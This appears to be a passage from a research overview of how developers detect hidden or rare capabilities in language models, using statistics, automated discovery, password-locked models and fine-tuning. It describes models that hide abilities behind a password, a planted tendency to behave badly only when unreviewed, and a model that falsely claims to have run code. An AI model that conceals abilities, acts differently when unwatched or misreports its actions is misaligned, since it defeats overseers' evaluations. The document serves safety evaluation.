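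Testing a model on everything would be expensive, so the ACE system chooses what to test next. It turns each capability's description into an embedding and reduces this to a point z in a low-dimensional space. The tested model's score is an unknown function f(z). ACE fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the scores it has so far, which gives an estimated score and a variance for every untested capability. One version of ACE next tests the capability with the largest variance.

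This works if similar capabilities have similar scores, which is often true but not when an ability is surprising. If a model were bad at most chemistry but good at planning one type of route, ACE would estimate a low score for that type until it tested it. It might never test it, because ACE saves work by running fewer tests and leaving some capabilities untested. ACE can also choose only from the capabilities that o4-mini listed at the start, so it is more useful for measuring how strong a listed capability is than for discovering a new kind of capability.

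*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with hand-written tasks and at least three related models. The system repeatedly merges models' weights to make new ones, while a scientist model makes the tasks harder, easier or different depending on how many of the models solve them. Between them, eight small merged models could answer about 10 percentage points more benchmark questions than one large model answering once. Their advantage over eight answers from a single small model was about 2 points, so most of the gain came from having more attempts.

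Their purpose is to build better models, and this affects which tasks they keep. The scientist tries to solve each of its own tasks, and the system drops any that none of the models can solve, because the task may be impossible. That is sensible for training, but in a search for dangerous abilities it could also remove a task that a model would solve once in a hundred attempts.

### Whether the search would find the chemistry route

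If the company in the chemistry example ran ACD on its model, the scientist would first have to generate a task that requires a synthesis route. In the GPT-4o run, 32 task families were about cooking and none of the 25 clusters was named for chemistry, although the cluster on scientific reasoning may include a few chemistry tasks.

A scientist model learned what counts as interesting from human writing. When Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist, it produced 2,873 new task families, many on subjects such as quantum-inspired linguistics and languages for aliens. *Beyond Benchmarking*, an earlier version of the work, also reports questions about alien communication and the nature of consciousness. These are popular topics. A scientist model might never propose a less popular one, such as combining reaction conditions from three old patents.

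Running the search again may not help much, because three shorter runs with different random starting points covered roughly the same subjects. Lu and colleagues see this as an advantage, since it gives each model a stable "capability signature", but it also suggests that a scientist model will keep missing the same things. Using a different scientist model is more likely to help. Sonnet 3.5 covered areas that GPT-4o had left out, so the researchers suggest using several.

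If the scientist did propose the task, the novelty filter might reject it. The filter compares task descriptions, and a request for a synthesis route to a nerve agent reads much like a request for a synthesis route to a dye. If the archive already contained several dye tasks, GPT-4o might classify the nerve agent task as not new.

A commercial chatbot would probably refuse the request anyway, and ACD would score the refusal as 0. ACD's instructions tell the scientist that a failure means either that the subject could not solve the task or that the task was faulty, and do not mention refusal. The report could therefore list planning hazardous routes among the things the chatbot cannot do, which is worse than leaving it out. The scientist might also refuse to write the task. *ANCHOR* (2026), a project that tests AI agents for misuse, reports a similar problem with existing auditor models. They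 either refuse to play malicious users or fail to get harmful results, so estimates of the risk come out too low.

Recording refusals separately would be easy and would keep the report from being falsely reassuring, but it would not show whether the model could have done the task. To find that out, developers can test a version of the model that they have fine-tuned not to refuse.

A model that was willing to answer might still fail. In the published experiments it had no tools, only one turn, and at most 1,000 tokens for each response, so a route with many intermediate steps might not fit. The 60% threshold is also poorly suited to dangerous capabilities, where even a rare success can matter. With five independent attempts, a model that gets the route right 30% of the time has only about a 16% chance of meeting the threshold, and one that gets it right 1% of the time has about a 1 in 100,000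 chance.

Grading is also a problem, because it is hard to tell whether a route works, and ACD's judge is least reliable on hard questions. It would probably pass many routes that sound plausible but don't work, making a real one hard to find among the false alarms. It also sometimes fails correct answers. In one published example, it failed GPT-4o's correct solution to 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0. The survey participants could not have determined whether a route works either, since few people can assess a synthesis in two minutes.

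### Stronger scientists, tools and laboratories

Some of these problems should shrink as models improve. GPT-4o is now two and a half years old, and the leading models of late 2026 are far better at mathematics, programming and science. They would write harder tasks and make fewer grading mistakes. Lu and colleagues expected this in 2025, suggesting that the new reasoning models would make much more effective scientists.

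A scientist that is stronger than the subject has an advantage because it can solve the task itself and compare answers. But developers most need to test their strongest model, and they have no stronger scientist to test it with. They can still give the scientist more time or better information than the subject has. Checking a route one step at a time against a database of known reactions is easier than inventing the route. A literature search could also show whether the route had been published, which would help distinguish memory from planning.

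A laboratory could check a model's output without relying on any model's judgment. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) describes GALILEO, a system for developing medicines in which models propose hypotheses and designs, robots and people run experiments, and the results feed back into the next proposals. A similar system could test whether a model's synthesis routes work.

Laboratory testing would be much slower than ACD and cost far more than 9 cents a task, so it could check only a small selection of answers. Nobody should make a chemical weapon to find out whether a model's route to it works, so the laboratory would have to use harmless compounds that are about as difficult to make. Success would be strong evidence that the model can plan routes, but weaker evidence that it can plan them for hazardous compounds, which may need unusual reactions.

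These improvements help more with grading than with choosing tasks, because anyone who sets up a laboratory to test synthesis planning has already thought of that ability. A stronger scientist model might come up with abilities that no person would have listed, which is the best reason to keep developing the approach. A fair trial would be to train a model to have an unusual but harmless ability, keep that ability secret from the people running the search, and see whether the scientist model finds it. *AuditBench* used this design for hidden behaviours, and it would also work for capabilities.

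## Estimating how much testing has missed

A search that finds nothing is some evidence that any behaviour it missed is rare, because a common one would probably have turned up. Developers can use statistical methods to estimate how rare a behaviour must be for the tests to have missed it, and how likely the next test is to reveal something new.

### What a clean run of tests rules out

Suppose the company in the chemistry example gives its model 10,000 prompts, and none of the answers contains a complete hazardous route. If each prompt independently has the same chance p of producing one, the chance that n prompts produce none is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if an event never occurs in n independent trials, its rate is below about 3/n with 95%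 confidence. This means that if the rate were higher, n trials would pass without the event less than 5% of the time.

For 10,000 prompts the limit is 0.03%. In a billion uses, that would still allow up to 300,000 hazardous answers.

Many worrying behaviours could be much rarer. If one query in 100 million triggers a behaviour, 10,000 tests have a 99.99% chance of missing it. Over a billion uses, it will appear ten times on average, with only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of never appearing. To bring the limit down to 1 in 100 million, the company would need 300 million clean tests, and a grader would have to check every answer.

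The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand rewordings of the same 20 questions may give little more information than 20 tests. If the company's chemists write the prompts, they may not think of what a stranger would try, so the true rate among users could be well above 3/n.

### Counting the findings that turn up once

The rule of three applies to one behaviour that the tester has named in advance. For a broader search, which may produce hundreds of different findings, the useful measure is the discovery probability, the chance that the next test shows something no earlier test has shown. Good-Turing estimation estimates this probability by dividing the number of findings seen exactly once by the number of tests. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it came out of his work with Alan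 Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park.

*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a language model asked 15 times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. The model answered Saudi Arabia eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each. Three answers appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next answer will be new is 3/15, or 20%. The true chance was 21% under the answer probabilities that the researchers assumed for the example.

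To see why this works, suppose we set aside each of the 15 answers in turn and check whether the other 14 include it. The answer is new in three cases, the ones where a country appeared only once. A finding with probability p turns up exactly once in n tests with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Adding this up over all findings and dividing by n gives the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is the average discovery probability after n − 1 tests rather than n. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average. The tester can calculate it without knowing how many findings exist or how common each one is.

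Small samples make the estimate unreliable. If the model had answered Qatar twice and Saudi Arabia seven times, the estimate would have dropped from 20% to 13%. The error shrinks slowly as the sample grows. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the error after N samples is at most 1/N + 2.42√(ln 80 / N). For 10,000 samples this is about 5 percentage points. The error is usually much smaller, but this formula can't give a developer a firm guarantee about one-in-a-million events.

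A discovery probability also doesn't determine how many findings remain. If the probability is 1%, there could be one unseen finding that turns up in 1% of tests, or a million that each turn up in one test in 100 million. The number of unseen findings is harder to estimate than the probability. In 1976 Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted tried to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew but never used in his works, based on the words that appear there only a few times. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts that their estimate was at least 35,000.

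### Software testing as a search for species

Fuzzing tests a program automatically by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it fail. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares this to surveying insects in a rainforest. Each input corresponds to a captured insect, and the input's species is defined by the path it takes through the code and whether it crashes the program.

Böhme ran a fuzzer called American Fuzzy Lop on an image-reading library that many web browsers use. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them exactly once. The estimated discovery probability was 447 divided by 63.6 million, or about 1 in 142,000. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimate fell to about 1 in 1.3 million. No input had crashed the program. Since a first crash would count as a new species,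 the discovery probability is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

The fuzzer's display showed how many paths it had found and how long ago it had found the latest one, but not how likely it was to find another. Between the 12-hour and 24-hour marks, new paths became about nine times rarer. The path count grew by only about 150 in that period, which suggested that the search was slowing down. But the time since the latest path was 18 minutes at the first mark and 31 seconds at the second, so a tester who relied on that figure might have thought that the search was speeding up.

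Böhme's estimates of the total number of paths were less reliable. The formula adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found, where f₁ is the number of paths seen exactly once and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. It gives about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and had almost stopped finding new ones, so the first estimate was too high and the second too low.

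This fuzzer's progress is hard to forecast partly because it builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, so its chance of a discovery can suddenly rise. Ten minutes into the run, Böhme's method forecast that the fuzzer would have covered 71.7% of the program's statements after 15 minutes, but it had covered 83.3%. Eight of the eleven forecasts of this kind were within about one percentage point of the actual figure.

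*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) argues that such statistics do not work for vulnerabilities found by fuzzing. An ecologist can estimate how many fish are in a lake from two catches by counting the fish that appear in both. With fuzzing, it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw. The method also requires the two catches to be statistically independent, and Spring says that program outputs are not.

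Counting paths avoids the problem of telling crashes apart, because software can compare two paths. But developers want to know about vulnerabilities, and a path is not a vulnerability. Spring's point about independence is right for fuzzers that adapt to earlier results, as the failed forecast shows. It is weaker for simpler fuzzers that ignore those results, because their inputs are independent.

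Both objections are more serious for language models. If two synthesis routes share four of their five steps, chemists could disagree about whether they are the same finding. Tests are also often not independent. Automated Capability Discovery was still accepting about 20% of proposals near the end of its run, but that rate is not a Good-Turing estimate, because the scientist model had seen earlier tasks before it proposed new ones.

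### From a fuzzer's inputs to real users

A fuzzer's inputs have little to do with how people use a program. A flaw on the sign-in screen affects far more users than one behind an obscure menu, even if a fuzzer reaches both equally often. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) therefore applies the same formula to beta testing, in which a sample of users tries a product before release. If s defects appear exactly once in n reports, s/n is the paper's upper bound on the probability that the next user will encounter a defect nobody has seen.

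Their argument treats every defect seen once as coming from an imagined endless supply of defects so rare that none ever appears twice. Some are ordinary defects that happened to appear once, so s/n is too high on average. For a decision about release, an overestimate is safer than an underestimate.

This requires every report to be an independent encounter by a typical user. Crash reports that software sends automatically may come close, but public lists of bugs do not, because most bugs get one entry no matter how many people encounter them. The users after release must also resemble the beta testers, which is doubtful for misuse because few beta testers are trying to make a chemical weapon.

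Even when the assumptions are true, the bound holds only on average. The researchers tested it on simulated products, including one with 20 defects equally likely to appear in a report. With 25 reports, the mean estimate was 29.3% and the true mean was 27.7%. But the estimate from a single sample was at least as high as the true value only 53% of the time with 25 reports, and only 57% with 50. A developer who wants to be 95% sure needs to add a margin. If every defect in the sample has appeared at least twice, the formula gives a bound of zero, although under the rule of three, an unseen defect could still have a rate of up to about 3/n.

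Users cannot find some defects until a developer repairs others. If a program always crashes when users open a certain menu, they cannot report defects inside that menu. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that these hidden defects cannot affect more users than the number who reach the menu, but that each estimate applies only to the current version. Repairing a common crash could expose a common defect behind it, so the developer has to test again. A chatbot's refusals can hide its abilities in the same way.

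*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts Good-Turing estimation to machine-learning systems. It counts a situation as poorly covered when the developer has fewer than a chosen number of examples of it, not only when the developer has none. This change is sensible because testing a situation once is not much better than not testing it.

### How many theorems a model could name

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, use similar statistics to estimate how much a language model knows but has not yet shown. Their method, KnowSum, has five steps:

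1. Ask the model the same question many times.
2. Discard answers that an outside source does not confirm.
3. Group different names for the same thing, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "theorem of Pythagoras".
4. Count how many items appeared once, twice, three times and so on.
5. Use these counts to estimate how many new items further questioning would produce.

For theorems, the researchers asked each model 30,000 times for 20 examples. They accepted a name if it contained the word "theorem" and matched a page on Wikipedia or in one of two mathematical databases.

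Let n_s be the number of items that appeared exactly s times. If the questioning continues for t times as long again, the classical estimate of the number of new items is tn₁ − t²n₂ + t³n₃ − …, with alternating signs. Vipulanandan and colleagues note that it works well when t is at most 1 but can become unstable beyond that. KnowSum uses t = 100, so each item seen three times would add a million to the estimate. It therefore keeps only the first k terms and shrinks them:

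estimated new items = Σ −(−t)^s · P(B ≥ s) · n_s, for s from 1 to k,

where B is the number of successes in k independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/(t + 1). For k = 8, the value that suited most models, an item seen once adds about 7.7 to the estimate, an item seen twice subtracts about 26, and an item seen three times adds about 52.

GPT-4o named 702 theorems, and KnowSum estimated that it could name 1,189 in total. The older GPT-3.5 named 868, but its estimated total was lower, at 1,064, because fewer of its answers were rare. Li and colleagues consider the ranking by estimated total more plausible because GPT-4o was trained on more text. However, the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the counts. With the weights above, ten more theorems seen exactly twice would remove about 260 of the estimated 487 that GPT-4o had not yet named.

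The paper reports that models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge, but its detailed results vary much more. The table gives the lowest and highest share among the nine models tested.

| Task | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Name theorems | 19% | 84% |
| Name any mathematical concepts | 26% | 87% |
| Name diseases of particular body parts | 25% | 97% |
| Name any human diseases | 23% | 100% |
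| Find medical documents | 20% | 31% |
| Answer medical questions | 10% | 15% |
| Suggest uses for language models | 21% | 57% |
| Describe a dream job | 21% | 70% |

Of the 72 shares behind this table, 39 lie between 20% and 50%. For theorems, only one of the nine does.

KnowSum also measures what a model tends to list, which can be less than what it knows. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named 120 theorems and had an estimated total of 201, while Mistral 7B, a much smaller and older model, named 753 and had an estimated total of 1,194. Mistral 7B almost certainly does not know six times as many theorems as Claude, which probably kept repeating the same famous ones. Clearer instructions and more random sampling also raised both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total, though neither can change what a model has learned. A direct question about an obscure theorem might reveal knowledge that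 a request for a list never would.

Li and colleagues checked the method by hiding some of the answers and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the rest, while the published totals are extrapolations to 100 times as many answers. The method also works only for items that a computer can check and tell apart. The researchers point out that knowing a theorem's name is not the same as understanding it, and that proof techniques would be much harder to count.

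### Forecasting rare answers from near misses

Most tests record only whether a model gave a harmful answer. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so a tester can also measure how likely a harmful answer was, even when the model didn't give one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast rare behaviours before anyone has seen them.

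"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" defines a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses can have a small but nonzero p. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest p, so the goal is to predict how high p will get across many more queries than were tested.

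To do this, they convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the part of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, suggests that for the highest scores, log S(ψ) is close to a straight line, aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in their test. To forecast the score that only one query in n will exceed, they set log(1/n) = aψ + b, solve for ψ, and convert the result back to a probability.

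Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a p of about 1 in 9 million, so that −log p is 16, and the worst of 1,000 has a p of about 1 in 160,000, so that −log p is 12. The factor is 12/16, or 0.75. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 queries takes two tenfold increases, so the forecast for −log p is 12 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 6.75, or a p of about 1 in 850. This forecast can be made even if none of the 1,000 tests produced a harmful answer.

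Jones and colleagues tested this on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest p among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time.

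The average error was 1.7 powers of ten. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

A fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for harmful help because a model could word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Their predictions of when the worst query would be more likely than not to produce such an answer were correct 75% of the time.

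This improves on the rule of three because the tester learns from near misses. But the forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and people send leading chatbots billions of queries a day. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the later ones. That assumption fails when a malicious user learns from each refusal, or when a behaviour depends on an exact phrase that no test query comes near. The tester also has to name the behaviour first, since otherwise there is no p to measure.

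### Predicting scores on tasks nobody has tried

Some researchers try to predict whether a model can do a task without running the model on it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks by the abilities they require. Its system, ADeLe, has 18 scales, including logical reasoning, understanding what other people are thinking, and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0, for a task that does not need the ability, to 5 or more. A language model rates each task using written descriptions and examples for each level.

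The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks and gave them to 15 language models. They used the results to build a profile of each model's abilities on the same scales used to rate the questions. A model at level 2 in some ability will probably fail a new task that requires level 4, however strong its other abilities are.

For more precise predictions, they trained a standard statistical method on the ratings and on each model's successes and failures. They also gave it a nineteenth number, for how hard it is to guess the right answer. They measured the predictions by AUC, as the X-ray researchers did, so random predictions would score 0.5.

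| What was new to the predictor | AUC with ability ratings | AUC with text embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Individual questions | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Whole types of task | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Whole collections of tests | 0.75 | 0.48 |

The ratings help most on the least familiar tasks, where a predictor that used only embeddings of the questions' text did no better than guessing. Even with the ratings, predictions for OpenAI's o1, the best model in the study, scored 0.85 on familiar tasks but 0.71 on new collections. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the decline to a shortage of very hard questions. The best models still often succeeded at level 5, so the data did not show the limits of their abilities. Leading models are now much stronger than o1, which makes this problem worse unless somebody adds harder questions.

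Two projects extend the approach. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) builds on ADeLe to measure a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts how well AI agents will do on programming tasks by treating an agent's ability as the sum of the language model's ability and that of the software that runs it. Its predictions were very good for new combinations of familiar models and software, but only a coarse first estimate for an entirely new set of tasks.

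For dangerous capabilities, the main advantage is that nobody has to produce or grade a hazardous answer. The company in the chemistry example could describe a route-planning task, rate what it requires, and compare the ratings with the model's profile. If the model seemed capable, the company could test it more thoroughly. But someone would have to think of the task first. The prediction also relies on general patterns, so it would be least reliable for a model that was unexpectedly good at one narrow task.

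### What the estimates take for granted

All these methods need a source of inputs and a way of sorting the results, and each estimate holds only for the combination used. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives two examples. Some faults in a phone app appear only when the battery is low, so a fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery won't find them however long it runs. A fuzzer may also find a way to gain forbidden access to a system, but nobody will notice if the checking software detects only memory errors.

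A new prompt can greatly change a language model's results. Testers could have used thousands of plain arithmetic questions to measure a model's success rate very precisely and still not known how much adding "Let's think step by step" would raise it.

*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that search for new knowledge and then retrain on what they find. Good-Turing estimation measures how much of what the current system tends to produce is missing from one batch of outputs, not how much valid knowledge remains undiscovered. If retraining has made the system repeat a few early successes, its probability of discovering something new can be close to zero while most of the subject is still unexplored.

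The estimate depends just as much on how the answers are sorted. Suppose the chemistry company collects 10,000 answers from its model and sorts them into 40 broad topics. If every topic appears many times, the estimated discovery probability is zero. If the company instead sorts the same answers by their exact sequence of reactions, and 6,000 sequences appear only once, the estimate is 60%. Both calculations are correct, but if nobody has considered that the model might devise a new hazardous route, the company will file an answer containing one under organic synthesis with hundreds of others. The answer will not count as new in the estimate, and the company will not learn that the model can devise such routes.

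These methods are therefore most useful for an unknown level, where the developer already knows what to count. They can help with an unknown method if the developer repeats the tests with different prompts or tools and checks whether new findings appear. For an unknown kind, they can at most pick out the findings that appeared only once. A person who read those might notice one that didn't fit any existing category.

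## Altering a model to bring out what prompts do not

Besides testing a model as it stands, a developer can alter it and watch what changes. Fine-tuning the model on a task can bring out an ability that ordinary prompts leave hidden. The developer can also add a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's activations while it runs. A computer can search for steering vectors that greatly change the model's behaviour, without anyone deciding beforehand what the new behaviour should be.

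Both methods require more access than a chat window gives. Developers have it, and so does anyone who downloads a model with public weights. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights.

### Locking an ability behind a password

It is hard to measure how often fine-tuning misses a hidden ability, because researchers know of only a few real cases. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore hid abilities on purpose by training models to do a task well when the prompt contains a password and badly otherwise. The password stands in for an unusual prompt that works but that evaluators have not thought of.

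For programming, the researchers started with a DeepSeek model of 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned one copy on GPT-4's answers to make it as good as possible, then trained a much smaller model, Pythia-1B, to imitate that copy. Pythia-1B's answers look like serious attempts but are poor. The researchers then fine-tuned a second copy of the DeepSeek model on answers from both, using the strong copy's answer when a problem had the password before and after it and Pythia-1B's answer when the password was missing. The finished model programs about as badly as Pythia-1B unless the prompt includes the password.

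The lock provides a fixed scale for measuring elicitation, from the model's accuracy without the password to its accuracy with it. A tester who has the model but not the password tries to raise accuracy from the lower figure towards the higher one. If a model solved 10% of problems without the password and 60% with it, a method that raised accuracy to 50% without the password would have recovered four fifths of the hidden ability.

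The researchers locked four abilities in this way: writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining errors in programs, and answering questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects.

### How little training undoes the lock

Fine-tuning on correct answers quickly undid most of the locks. For the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were hardly better than four. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that a one-letter answer is easier to memorise and gives the model less information than a full written solution. After training, performance remained well below the top of the scale only on the task of explaining faults, probably because the model could not closely imitate the reference explanations.

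Training on one locked subject usually unlocked others too. When the researchers locked a model on both programming and mathematics, training it on demonstrations of either one improved both. This happened even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were already weaker. The researchers suggest that answering correctly in general remains a more prominent option for the model than answering correctly only in biology. Demonstrations from a subject they had never locked were not very effective.

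If the company's model in the chemistry example plans all synthesis routes badly when given ordinary prompts, training it on a few good routes to harmless compounds might bring out the whole ability, including the hazardous part. But if the model already plans harmless routes well and fails only on hazardous ones, training on harmless routes might achieve little, because they would resemble the subject that was never locked.

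The demonstrations also have to be good. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, the locked model surpassed Llama 7B but often stayed far below its own hidden level, no matter how many answers it trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's early tests of Claude 3, in which the company looked for weapons-related and hacking abilities by fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The same problem occurs whenever a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who write the demonstrations.

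If nobody can write good answers but somebody can recognise them, reinforcement learning is an alternative. The researchers used a version called expert iteration, in which the locked model answers 640 problems, a grader picks the best 64 answers, and the model trains on those. Fifty rounds recovered most of the ability to program and to explain faults. This worked less well for mathematics, because a model that imitates Pythia-1B solves so few problems that there is little to reward. When the researchers locked a model to produce random tokens, there were no good answers to reward.

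If a model gets a synthesis route right only once in 10,000 attempts, a round of 640 attempts has about a 94% chance of containing no correct route to reward. Fifty rounds would also require a person or a program to grade 32,000 routes.

Real hidden abilities may be harder to release than those in password-locked models. The locks depend on one simple condition, and the researchers had just trained the strong behaviour into the model, which probably made it easy to recover. To check this, they trained tiny models from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions to four digits, with the lock present from the start. These models needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked by later fine-tuning, but still only a small number. Experiments on locked models also don't cover abilities that need a tool or a very large training run, since a password alone releases everything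 the researchers hid.

Fine-tuning therefore works well when the method is unknown, provided the tester has good examples or a reliable grader. It also requires a specific task to train on. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes this kind of elicitation as training a model to perform the particular dangerous task being tested. A company that has never thought of planning new routes has no examples of them and no reason to collect any. Training on a related task might bring out the ability by accident, but nobody would test for it.

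### Revealing an ability or teaching it

If the company fine-tunes its model on 2,000 harmless routes and the model then plans hazardous ones, the model may have had the ability all along, or the company may have just taught it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the difference matters because someone with little data or computing power may be able to bring out an existing ability, whereas teaching a new one takes more of these resources, and how much more is easier to predict. Comparing scores from before and after training cannot show which happened, because the model would start with the same low score whether it lacked the ability or had it but never showed it.

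Greenblatt and colleagues knew their models already had the abilities they were testing for, because they had hidden those abilities themselves. In the clearest case of training revealing an ability, they trained locked models on the weak model's poor answers, which were no better than what the locked models already produced. Accuracy still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. With an ordinary model, a tester has to infer from how the training went whether it revealed an ability or taught a new one.

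Donoway and colleagues propose to measure how much information the training had to supply. Before the model learns from each example, the tester records its loss, −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer. An answer that the model considered a coin toss costs 1 bit, and one that it gave a chance of 1 in 1,000 costs about 10 bits. After training, the tester measures the average loss on new examples, L_test. The excess description length, or EDL, is

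EDL = Σ −log₂ p_{i−1}(y_i | x_i) − n · L_test, for i from 1 to n,

where x_i and y_i are the i-th question and its answer, and p_{i−1} is the model as it stood after the first i − 1 examples. The sum is what the answers cost while the model was learning. The last term is what the same number of answers would cost the finished model. The difference is the part of the information that the model absorbed and can use on new questions.

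Two models can start and end training with the same scores but have very different EDLs. For example, both might begin by guessing at a yes-or-no question, at 1 bit per answer, and finish at 0.1 bits after 1,000 examples. If the first falls to 0.1 bits after five examples, its EDL is 5 × 0.9, or 4.5 bits. If the second improves steadily over all 1,000, its average excess is 0.45 bits and its EDL is about 450 bits. The first model therefore needed much less information from the training examples to reach the same score. If the answers were random, neither model would learn anything useful for new questions, and the EDL would be close to zero however long the training lasted.

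*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Revealing an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform equally well, and often a few bits in a single example brought out a large part of the model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

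Another approach is to train only a small part of the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A hundred parameters can hold little of a new skill, so most of the improvement they produced must have come from the parts of the model that stayed fixed.

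Neither measure clearly shows, in a single case, whether training brought out an ability or taught it. A model may know a subject but not the answer format the test requires. Its loss then drops sharply during the first few examples as it learns the format, and Donoway and colleagues treat this early drop as separate from gaining the ability. A few examples can also carry a lot of information, because one example can rule out many possible rules at once. And training on 2,000 routes could both bring out knowledge of reactions that the model already had and teach it to put them in a workable order.

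### Comparing with a model that lacks the ability

A control model strengthens the evidence. If two similar models train on the same examples and only one improves quickly, that one probably had some of the ability already. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) developed this idea for hidden tendencies, things a model can do but does only in certain situations.

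In one method, researchers train a random fraction of a model's weights, or of an adapter's (a small set of extra weights added for fine-tuning), on examples that openly show the suspected behaviour. They then divide the model's score for that behaviour by the score it reaches when they train all of those weights, so a result of 1 means that training only a fraction made no difference. A model that already has the tendency should get close to 1 with fewer trainable weights than a model without it.

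In the first experiment, the researchers made five pairs of models. One model in each pair behaved badly, for example by failing to mention obvious dangers, but only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. Its twin always behaved well. The researchers could not tell the twins apart with any of ten kinds of prompting attack. But when they trained only 5% of each model's weights on 450 open examples of the bad behaviour, the model with the hidden tendency picked it up more strongly than its twin in all five pairs. The difference depends on how many weights can change. If too few can, neither model learns anything, and if too many can, both learn the behaviour and the difference disappears.

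The training examples did not have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. Kane and colleagues also tested seven of the *AuditBench* models, including one already trained to be sceptical of certain AI legislation. They trained that model on examples that dismissed a company's internal safety checks and urged rapid release. After limited training, all seven could still be distinguished from the ordinary model they came from, most clearly at 10–20% of the adapter.

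The next experiment tested a tendency that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. An earlier search through a very large number of prompts had found this behaviour, but no prompts that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter trainable, the model reached 0.64 of its full score for pretending to run code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. Those two served as controls within the same model, which is useful when no suitable twin model is available.

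These results concern tendencies, and Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method raises a false alarm or misses something. A version for capabilities would have the further problem that a stronger model learns most things faster than a weaker one. If the chemistry company used last year's model as its control, the new model would probably learn to plan routes faster whether or not it already had that ability. Comparing tasks within one model avoids this problem, but the company would have to find a second task that is as hard as planning routes and that the model has had no chance to learn.

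The company could also ask the model as it was before fine-tuning for a route 10,000 times. If a route has ten steps, with five plausible reactions at each, there are nearly 10 million combinations. Even two or three correct routes would then be very unlikely to come from guessing, and the training would only have made the model use an existing ability more often. A few right answers to multiple-choice questions would show nothing, because guessing could easily produce them. Finding no correct routes would be much weaker evidence that the model lacked the ability, since a locked model can fail repeatedly at a task it can do after one demonstration.

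How much this matters depends on what access people will have to the model. If customers can only send prompts, an ability that takes 2,000 training examples to appear may stay out of their reach. If the company publishes the weights, anyone who can pay for the training can repeat it.

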